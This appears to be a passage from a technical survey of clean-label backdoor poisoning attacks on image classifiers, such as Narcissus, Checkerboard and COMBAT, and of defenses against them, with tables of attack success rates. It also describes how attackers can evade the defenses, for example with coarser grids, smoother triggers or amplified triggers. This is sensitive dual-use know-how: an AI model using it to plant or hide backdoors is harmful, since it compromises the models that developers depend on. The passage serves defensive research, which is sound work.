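| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 23% | 11% | 89% |
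| Reflection (a fake reflection as the trigger) | 54% | 13% | 85% |
| **Narcissus** | **50%** | **10%** | **89%** |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 11% | 89% |
| Luo and colleagues | 70% | 12% | 87% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% | 12% | 90% |
| Hidden-trigger | 75% | 10% | 88% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93% | 13% | 89% |

Their ASR includes the target class's own test images, so it can't go much below 10%. Fine-tuning therefore removed nearly all of the Narcissus backdoor, at least as measured with this trigger.

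Several differences could explain the conflict with the 90.8%. Narcissus's starting rate of only 50% in this test can't be the main reason, because the attack that started at 93% also fell to near the floor. The larger number of poisoned images can't explain it either, since more poison should, if anything, make a backdoor harder to remove.

Trigger strength is a better candidate. Narcissus normally triples its trigger at test time, while Yu and colleagues tested without this amplification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck image's "truck" score is 5 points above its "bird" score and the trigger adds 6 points to "bird". A repair that halves the trigger's effect cuts the gain to 3, and the model answers "truck". With the trigger tripled, the gain after the same repair is 9 and the model answers "bird", so the repair would appear to have failed.

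The strength of the repair probably matters too. Yu and colleagues credit the result to using a clean training set, which may have been much larger than 1,000 images. They also accepted a bigger loss of accuracy, since their unpoisoned model scored 93%. No published test separates these causes, for example by fine-tuning one Narcissus model at several learning rates and measuring the ASR at both trigger strengths.

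Repair methods with the same name can differ widely in strength. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned models with a BadNets backdoor in two software setups. In BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.5% and cleared the backdoor from all 11 models. In their own setup, the ASR was still 37% after fine-tuning, and only one model in eight was clear. The poison rate and the exact network also differed between the setups. Still, if BadNets, the best-known backdoor, can look either fragile or persistent, the conflicting results on Narcissus may need no special explanation.

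### FT-SAM, ANP and D3 on Checkerboard

Newer repair methods rely on guesses about where in the network a backdoor sits.

- **FT-SAM** fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights w that still work after a small disturbance ε, by minimizing the largest value of L(w + ε). It concentrates on neurons with large weights, where its designers expect to find the backdoor.
- **ANP** (adversarial neuron pruning) disturbs the neurons' weights in the most damaging way and removes the neurons that react most strongly.
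- **D3** pushes the weights away from their starting values, on the assumption that a backdoor depends on a narrow range of weights.

Yang and colleagues ran all three on Checkerboard models, with 5% of the data as trusted images for FT-SAM.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | IN-100 accuracy | IN-100 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% | 69.94% | 83.76% |
| FT-SAM | 94.54% | 94.81% | 69.85% | 83.51% |
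| ANP | 94.15% | 95.51% | 68.87% | 83.68% |
| D3 | 93.85% | 95.61% | 68.45% | 84.15% |

None of them lowered the ASR by even one point. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Checkerboard backdoor is spread across many features rather than concentrated in a few large or sensitive neurons. However, they infer this from the failures and didn't look for the backdoor in the weights.

The repairs may also have been too weak. FT-SAM changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a hundredth of a point and the ASR by less than one point, so it may have barely changed the network. Running the same settings on a BadNets model would help to settle this. If they removed that backdoor but not Checkerboard's, the trigger would be responsible for the difference. Yang and colleagues report these repairs only for Checkerboard.

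### Searching for the trigger first

A defender who knew the trigger could easily remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to trusted pictures, keeping their true labels, and training on them. Some repair methods therefore try to reconstruct the trigger.

Neural Cleanse does this for each class c in turn. It looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize

Σ L(f(x·(1 − m) + p·m), c) + λ‖m‖₁.

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces. The first term is small when the model classifies all the patched pictures as class c, and the second keeps the patch small. Some patch works for every class, but the target class of a BadNets model needs an unusually small one. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index from how far each class's mask size lies from the typical size, and flags values above 2. It then retrains the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

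For Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues found that neither Neural Cleanse nor a follow-up method, TABOR, flagged any class. For Checkerboard, Yang and colleagues got anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on IN-100. Both teams attribute this to the search favoring small patches, while these triggers cover the whole image.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) examined the reconstructed patches for Narcissus. Every class had a patch that worked on about 96% of pictures and covered only 30 to 50 of the 1,024 pixels. The true target's patch was the sixth smallest of ten on a ResNet-18 and the ninth smallest on a VGG-19. The shape of the patches is in doubt, because Arazzi and Nocera elsewhere call them large and diffuse and Zeng and colleagues also describe whole-image patterns, but the target class doesn't stand out in either case.

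Other searches for the target class did little better. Arazzi and Nocera tried K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, on Narcissus models with four architectures, and it never ranked the true target first. MM-BD, which looks for a class that the network can predict with unusual confidence, ranked the true target first for one of the four, as did Arazzi and Nocera's own method. MM-BD also failed on Checkerboard, where the target's score of 5.03 fell within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96.

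I-BAU avoids the problem because it doesn't need to know the target. It solves

min over θ of max over δ of Σ L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a trusted picture and y for its true label. The inner step finds the single pattern δ, within a size limit, that causes the most errors across all the pictures. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies pictures with that pattern correctly. Repeating the two steps should eventually produce a pattern close to the trigger and remove the network's response to it.

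Zeng and Jia, who worked on Narcissus, had also developed I-BAU, so the team had good reason to run it properly. I-BAU usually removes a backdoor of this kind in one round, but on Narcissus the ASR kept fluctuating, and the trigger still had some effect after 100 rounds. Zeng and colleagues tried two optimizers and tuned the learning rate for each. They show the results only as curves, but they judge I-BAU more effective than the other two repairs they tried.

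### A repair from 2026 that removes Narcissus

Repair studies seldom include optimized clean-label triggers. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares seven repair methods on seven attacks. The only clean-label attack among them is SIG, which uses a fixed wave pattern instead of an optimized trigger. Arazzi and Nocera's study is an exception because it includes Narcissus. There seems to be no comparable recent test of COMBAT.

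The repair freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the repaired layer uses W + BA. If W is 512 × 512, it has 262,144 weights, while a rank-8 adapter has only 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192. An adapter this small can't rewrite the whole layer, which should limit the damage to ordinary features.

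Given a target class, the repair reconstructs a trigger for it as Neural Cleanse does and stamps that trigger on trusted images with their true labels. It then trains only the adapter on these and some unstamped images, which are included to protect accuracy. When the target is unknown, two tests each rank the classes by how suspicious they look, and the repair tries each class on a shortlist. The ASR before repair was about 100% on all four CIFAR-10 networks.

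| Network | Accuracy before | ASR after, target known | Change in accuracy | ASR after, target unknown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.3% | 0.5% | −4.0 points | 1.6% | −4.4 points |
| VGG-19 | 87.4% | 0.2% | −4.9 points | **76.2%** | −3.1 points |
| DenseNet | 89.6% | 8.7% | −1.9 points | 0.1% | −2.5 points |
| ViT (transformer) | 52.0% | 0.0% | −14.0 points | 0.0% | −14.0 points |

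The repair worked on all four models when the target class was known. When it had to be guessed, the repair failed on VGG-19 because the shortlist left out the true class. Repairing all ten classes is not a solution, because it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 22 points and left the ASR on VGG-19 at 100%.

These figures are a best case for the defender. During each repair, Arazzi and Nocera kept the model version with the lowest ASR among those that lost no more than five points of accuracy. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't measure the ASR. Choosing a class from the shortlist has the same problem, since Arazzi and Nocera kept the one whose repair made the attack collapse. Results also varied between runs, and another table gives an ASR of 15.3% for VGG-19 with a known target.

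The victim models are also unusual. A ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 76.3%, about 19 points lower than the one Zeng and colleagues poisoned. The number of poisoned images is unclear. The default poison rate of 0.2 can't be a share of the whole training set, because the target class is only a tenth of it. If it is a share of the target class, the attacker poisoned 1,000 images, forty times as many as in the original attack.

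### Is the trigger as persistent as real features?

Zeng and colleagues claim that their trigger is as persistent as the real features of the target class, so any attempt to remove it must hurt accuracy first. This is a stronger claim than saying that the trigger survived certain repairs.

The evidence comes from I-BAU. As the rounds went on, the patterns I-BAU found began to look like recognizable objects, and training against them lowered accuracy. This happened before the trigger lost its effect. The optimizer that produced clearer objects also lowered accuracy more.

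The drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the trigger. I-BAU trains a network to ignore whatever pattern fools it most, and in a network without a backdoor that pattern would come from real features. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues repaired each poisoned model and a twin trained the same way but with almost no poison. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered that of the BadNets models. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points in the twins and 2.10 in the BadNets models. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the difference between the poisoned models and their twins as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned models started about two points lower.

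Whether repair raises or lowers accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model. When the original training never lowered the learning rate, fine-tuning and two related repairs raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When it lowered the rate in the usual way, they cut accuracy by 0.78 points. Zeng and colleagues had no twin for comparison, so we can't tell whether removing the trigger caused the drop they saw.

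The results of Yu and colleagues point against the claim that Narcissus is tied to real features in a way that an arbitrary patch isn't. Fine-tuning left the Narcissus model with an accuracy of 89%, one point below the highest among the eight attacks. If the claim were true, repair should have reduced accuracy more.

Arazzi and Nocera also show that the repair doesn't always reduce accuracy. They built Narcissus-style triggers for traffic signs, with twice the usual budget and a modified objective. On a DenseNet, the repair cut the ASR from 80.6% to 0% while accuracy rose from 97.0% to 97.2%. On two other networks, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the same repair lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 6.8 points.

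They also found that repairs of the whole network, such as pruning and I-BAU, removed Narcissus from the CIFAR-10 models only when they also lowered accuracy by 18 to 76 points. This seems to support the persistence claim, but a large part of the damage comes from the repairs themselves, since in their tests I-BAU and another full-network repair lowered the accuracy of models without any backdoor by 20 to 31 points on average.

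A trigger's survival after repair doesn't show that it resembles a real feature. Checkerboard's grid has nothing to do with airplanes, yet it survived FT-SAM, ANP and D3.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. If the Narcissus trigger shares neurons with the bird class, removing it should reduce accuracy on birds more than on other classes, and most of that drop would not show up in overall accuracy. Arazzi and Nocera report only overall accuracy. Zeng and colleagues report target-class accuracy, which fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points in fine-pruning, but the trigger still worked after those repairs.

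A proper test would compare accuracy on birds after a successful repair with that of a completely clean twin given the same repair. Xu and colleagues allowed theirs up to ten poisoned images, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poison rate of zero, and checked that the ASR stayed below 5%. Ten images are too few to plant a BadNets backdoor, but Checkerboard worked with one.

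## Detecting the poisoned images and training around them

A developer who still has the training set can try to prevent a backdoor by deleting the poisoned images, filtering every image to remove the trigger, or training in a way that limits how much a few images can affect the network. A detector that looks for fine detail in each image caught every standard Narcissus trigger, and some filters that remove such detail nearly eliminated the Checkerboard backdoor. Both measures are much less effective against smoother triggers.

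### Why a few correctly labeled images blend in

Most detectors work best on dirty-label poison. A truck labeled "bird" still has truck features, so the network places it far from the real birds, and a few hundred such images form their own cluster. A poisoned bird with its true label has bird features plus a faint pattern, so it lies among the other birds.

Spectral Signatures, an early detector, finds the direction along which the features of one class vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Suppose the features of clean bird images have a standard deviation of s along their most variable direction, a share r of the class is poisoned, and the poison shifts an image's features by a distance d. The poison adds a variance of r(1 − r)d² along the shift, and it stands out only if this is comparable with s². That requires d to be about 3.5 times s with 500 mislabeled trucks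 among 5,000 birds, and about 16 times s with 20 poisoned birds in a class of 5,000.

Yang and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on Checkerboard. On CIFAR-10 it found none of the 20 poisoned images and flagged 15% of the clean ones. On IN-100 it again found none, although the attacker had poisoned 40% of the class. At that rate, a shift of about twice s would have been enough for detection. So the small number of poisoned images is only part of the explanation, and the trigger also moves the features too little. SCAn and Beatrix, which test whether a class splits into subgroups, scored the target class between 0.31 and 1.30 on the two datasets, far below their alarm threshold of 7.39.

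Detectors that inspect the trained model for an unusual class have the same difficulty. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), poisoning at a very low rate can implant an effective backdoor but leave too weak a signal for that class to stand out.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning on Narcissus

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on how quickly a network learns a trigger. Networks usually learn a dirty-label trigger within a few epochs, so the poisoned images soon have the lowest loss in the training set. ABL trains for a while and isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains with the gradient reversed on those images, so that the network unlearns what they have in common.

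Zeng and colleagues ran ABL with its original settings on CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target class and a small WideResNet as the victim.

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before unlearning | ASR before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.37% | – | 85.46% | – |
| 25 | 89.54% | 100% | 83.27% | **98.47%** |
| 250 | 89.41% | 100% | 75.31% | **100%** |

With 25 poisoned images, ABL isolated 500 images, of which three were birds and none was poisoned. Unlearning them lowered accuracy by about six points and left the backdoor in place. With 250 poisoned images, it isolated ten birds, three of them poisoned. A random 1% of the training set would have included two or three of the 250, so ABL did no better than chance.

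Only 10 of the 500 images ABL isolated were birds, while a random 500 would include about 50, so birds are harder than most classes for this network. ABL isolated 3 of the 250 poisoned birds and 7 of the 4,750 clean ones, a rate about eight times as high for the poisoned birds. This fits the idea that Narcissus makes birds easier to recognize, though three images are very few. The trigger seems to lower a hard image's loss to about the training-set average, which isn't low enough to stand out.

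Checkerboard defeated ABL too, but its poisoned images had losses at least as high as those of clean images. ABL lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.24% to 91.37% and left the ASR at 97.63%. ESTI, a 2025 method that also separates images by loss, left the ASR at 97.23%.

### Detectors designed to be more sensitive

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared their detector with seven earlier ones across 56 attack settings. The team included several of the researchers behind Narcissus. All seven earlier detectors failed on what the team calls the state-of-the-art clean-label attack, evidently Narcissus, and did poorly at poison rates as low as 0.05%.

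ASSET creates a loss gap between clean and poisoned images. The defender first adjusts a network to lower a loss on a small set of trusted images, which don't need labels, then raises the same loss on the whole training set. The two steps nearly cancel for clean images, because both sets contain similar images. Nothing cancels the increase for poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

When very few images are poisoned, raising the loss on 50,000 mostly clean images outweighs the first step, and every image ends up with a high loss. ASSET therefore uses an inner round of the same procedure to pick out suspicious images, then raises the loss only on those. Pan and colleagues report that ASSET was the only one of the eight methods to detect the clean-label attack. Their abstract gives no detection rate for it, and an independent test on Narcissus would be more convincing.

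*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how each training image changes the network's parameters and rejects the images whose influence looks like poisoning. Hailemariam and Eshete designed it specifically for clean-label attacks. Their project page gives no detection rates for individual attacks.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods and confusion training on Checkerboard. Confusion training gives trusted images wrong labels so that the network can't learn ordinary features, then looks for training images the network can still fit.

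| Detector | CIFAR-10: poisoned images flagged | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | IN-100: poisoned images flagged | IN-100: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 15% | 0% | 19% |
| Confusion training | 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| ASSET | 25.0% | 38.53% | 11.21% | 25.67% |
| PoisonSpot | 5.0% | 73.84% | not run | not run |

Every detector in the table did worse than random, flagging poisoned images at a lower rate than clean ones. PoisonSpot caught one of the 20 poisoned images. It needed over 100 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, so Yang and colleagues couldn't run it on IN-100. They were presenting an attack and had little reason to tune the defenses, but the gaps are probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

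These results don't show whether PoisonSpot detects Narcissus. ASSET apparently worked on one of the two triggers and failed on the other, so the differences between them could affect detection.

Detection may also be harder when the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained network. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned images were less distinct in the features of a fine-tuned network than in those of a network trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for BadNets, so the effect probably depends on the attack or how much of the network the developer retrains.

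### Frequency detection

The standard Narcissus trigger contains many sharp changes between neighboring pixels (high frequencies), which are rare in photographs. A defender can train a separate classifier to recognize images with many of these changes, without knowing anything about the victim model.

Zeng and colleagues found that such a detector caught every image with the standard Narcissus trigger, with an overall accuracy of 98.34%. If the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the detector wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the clean ones. At that rate, filtering the CIFAR-10 training set would delete about 1,660 clean images along with the 25 poisoned ones. Losing 3% of the data should reduce the trained model's accuracy only slightly. But a flagged image is weak evidence of an attack, since only about one in 67 would be poisoned.

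A smoother variant of the trigger lowered the detection rate to 58.96%, but it reached its 90.30% ASR with 400 poisoned images, or 0.8% of the training set, which is sixteen times the usual rate. Overall accuracy was 93.16%, compared with 95.59% for a clean model, and accuracy on birds fell from 93.60% to 91.30%. The standard attack with 25 images had no measurable effect on bird accuracy. Zeng and colleagues don't report how well the smoother trigger works with 25 images, or after the developer deletes the images the detector catches.

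Optimizing the trigger still helped under this restriction. An earlier smooth trigger, also with correct labels and 400 images, reached only 12.71%.

COMBAT includes a smoothing step by default. Huynh and colleagues measured the same kind of detector with and without it:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, no smoothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection rate, with smoothing | 16.20% | 23.33% | 34.33% |

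Frequency detection works well against the standard Narcissus trigger but poorly against COMBAT. COMBAT's test with 25 images presumably also used the smoothed trigger, but at a higher strength, which could make the trigger easier to detect.

A deployed system can also screen its inputs for high frequencies. FREAK, which measures how the model's prediction responds to small changes in an image's frequencies, caught 49.05% of images with the Checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 13.86% of clean ones. On IN-100 it caught 30.08%. Those detection rates are low for a pattern that changes at every pixel, and Yang and colleagues attribute them to the trigger's faintness.

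### Blurring and other filters

A developer can skip detection and filter every image. The Checkerboard grid alternates as quickly as an image allows, so filtering should affect it more than any other trigger. Yang and colleagues tried several filters without amplifying the trigger:

| Filter | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | IN-100 accuracy | IN-100 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% | 69.94% | 83.76% |
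| Weak Gaussian blur (σ = 0.5) | 94.29% | 95.97% | 69.5% | 80.26% |
| Strong Gaussian blur (σ = 1) | 93.08% | **0.67%** | 67.68% | 12.53% |
| Average over 3 × 3 pixels | 93.00% | 65.07% | 67.18% | 50.23% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 91.49% | **0.80%** | 69.42% | **0.21%** |
| Removing a block of the highest frequencies | 94.90% | **0.55%** | 68.85% | **2.33%** |

The amount of contrast each filter leaves in the grid explains most of the CIFAR-10 column. A 3 × 3 window on the grid covers five pixels of one shade and four of the other, so plain averaging leaves a ninth of the contrast. The strong blur gives the center pixel a weight of about 0.20, the four side pixels 0.50 in total and the four corners 0.30 in total. The center and corners share one shade, so the weights nearly cancel (0.20 − 0.50 + 0.30) and only about 1% of the contrast remains. The weak blur leaves about a third, which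 is evidently enough for the backdoor to work.

Removing the highest frequencies gave the best trade-off. It almost eliminated the backdoor on both datasets, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a loss of about one point on IN-100. The strong blur is less reliable on IN-100, where raising the test-time trigger to 24/255 brought the ASR back up to 42.31%.

An attacker who expects a filter can use a coarser grid. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of 20, the coarser trigger reached an ASR of 70.84% after the strong blur, and 99.84% when the attacker doubled the trigger at test time. On IN-100 it reached 55.63% with 650 images, half the class. Stronger compression helps somewhat. At JPEG quality 50, the coarser trigger's ASR fell to 3.10% on CIFAR-10, but doubling the trigger raised it to 52.67%, and accuracy was only 89.65%.

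Yang and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the grid, measures how much of it each image contains and subtracts that amount. A triggered image and its clean original should then be identical, except where adding the trigger pushed a pixel past pure black or white. Yet the ASR was still 50.04% on CIFAR-10, and 89.19% with a doubled trigger. This is hard to explain, because clipped pixels would have to matter in about half of all images, so the result is weak evidence that subtracting a known trigger is useless.

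### Training that limits the effect of poison

Some training methods reduce the influence of every image or the usefulness of every faint pattern, without identifying the poisoned images. Yu and colleagues tested several of them on Narcissus, using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a trigger of 16/255 with no amplification. Without a defense, the ASR was 50%. A model trained normally on unpoisoned data had 93% accuracy. Their ASR includes images from the target class, so the last column estimates the ASR without them.

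| Training method | Accuracy | ASR | ASR on other classes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Strong data augmentation | 90% | 23% | 14% |
| Differentially private training | 76% | 15% | 6% |
| Filtering out high frequencies | 86% | 16% | 7% |

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each image within a limit, here 8/255:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with no value of δ above 8/255.

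The network can't rely on a faint pattern, because the inner step can weaken or counter it in every image. This also keeps the network from using many faint patterns that would help it recognize real objects, which is one reason it loses ten points of accuracy.

Differentially private training caps the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so no single image can move the weights far. In theory, it is also well suited to defending against attacks that use very few poisoned images. If replacing one training image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, replacing k images changes it by at most e^(kε). If ε = 0.1 and a trigger succeeds 0.44% of the time without poison, 25 poisoned images give a factor of about 12, so the expected ASR is at most about 5%, ignoring a small correction that practical versions need. With 500 images the factor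 is e^50 and the guarantee is meaningless. Privacy that strict usually lowers accuracy by far more than the 17 points lost in this test.

Strong augmentation, which alters training images more heavily than the usual flips and crops, reduces accuracy the least of the methods in the table, by three points, but it also removes the least of the backdoor. Filtering reduced accuracy by seven points here, while removing a block of the highest frequencies did not reduce it in Yang and colleagues' test, so the choice of filter matters a great deal.

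These tests favor the defender, since Narcissus normally triples its trigger to 48/255, six times the change that adversarial training prepared the network for. An attacker can also design triggers with the defense in mind. When Yu and colleagues did this for each defense with their own attack, the ASR rose from 15% to 34% under adversarial training and from 12% to 52% under private training. They didn't try this with Narcissus.

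### When a diffusion model supplies training images

Developers with little data increasingly add synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Xiang and colleagues studied how this affects clean-label attacks. The attacker added the trigger to images that the diffusion model had already produced from clean originals, so the study did not test whether a trigger survives when poisoned images are regenerated.

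Each original image yielded four generated ones, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the target class. In a class of 100 originals, that means 100 poisoned images out of 500, compared with 20 out of 100 without generated data. Xiang and colleagues doubled the Narcissus trigger at test time.

| Training set | Narcissus, originals only | Narcissus, with generated images | COMBAT, originals only | COMBAT, with generated images |
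|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.93% | 6.40% | 10.77% | 8.77% |
| ImageNet-10 | 14.89% | 12.44% | 40.89% | 14.89% |
| CelebA | 73.20% | 75.20% | 44.77% | 17.31% |
| Caltech-101 | 19.53% | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.89% |
| Cars | 4.89% | 4.64% | 21.36% | 0.88% |
| Pets | 32.44% | 11.15% | 18.08% | 4.40% |
| **Average** | **25.31%** | **18.35%** | **22.70%** | **7.86%** |

COMBAT lost about two-thirds of its average ASR, although the attacker had poisoned more images. Narcissus lost less and kept its one strong result, on faces. Both attacks were already weak on most of these small datasets, so the table gives little evidence of how they would do on a full training set.

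Xiang and colleagues explain the drop in attack success with a theorem by Yu and colleagues, which implies that triggers work better when they lower a clean model's confidence in the true class. On ImageNet-10, a clean model's average confidence in the true class of triggered images was 0.33 for original images and 0.45 for generated ones. On Pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet both attacks lost most of their success. Part of the effect may come from having five times as much data, which helps the network learn the target class better and rely less on the trigger.

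Generated images aren't a dependable defense, because an attacker who controls the generation can build the trigger into the images. Xiang and colleagues' attack does this and averaged 71.74% on the same datasets. They also cleaned the poisoned images with DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to remove triggers. The ASR fell from 98.27% to 78.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet-10. They tested DataElixir only on their own trigger, so the result may not carry over to Narcissus or COMBAT.

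### Which defense for which trigger

| Trigger | Most effective measure tested | Price to the defender | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, standard | Frequency detector, which caught every triggered image | About 3% of clean images | Use a smoother trigger, measured only with 400 images |
| Narcissus, not amplified | Adversarial training | 10 points of accuracy | Amplify the trigger, untested against this defense |
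| COMBAT | None reliable; frequency detection caught 16% to 34% | About 3% of clean images, if the false alarms are similar | Nothing further |
| Checkerboard, default grid | Removing the highest frequencies | 0 to 1 point of accuracy | Use a coarser grid with 100 images instead of 20 |

A developer who can use only one measure should choose frequency filtering or detection, because it requires few resources and stops the versions of Narcissus and Checkerboard that need the fewest poisoned images. Attackers can evade it, but doing so took five to sixteen times as many poisoned images in published tests on CIFAR-10. An attacker who contributes only a handful of photographs may be unable to supply that many. The smoother Narcissus trigger also lowered accuracy on birds by more than two points, which a developer who checks accuracy class by class might notice.

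Adversarial and private training make sense only where a backdoor would do more harm than losing 10 to 17 points of accuracy. COMBAT is the hardest attack to filter out, but its attacker supplies the whole dataset, so a developer can avoid much of the risk by not relying on a single supplier.
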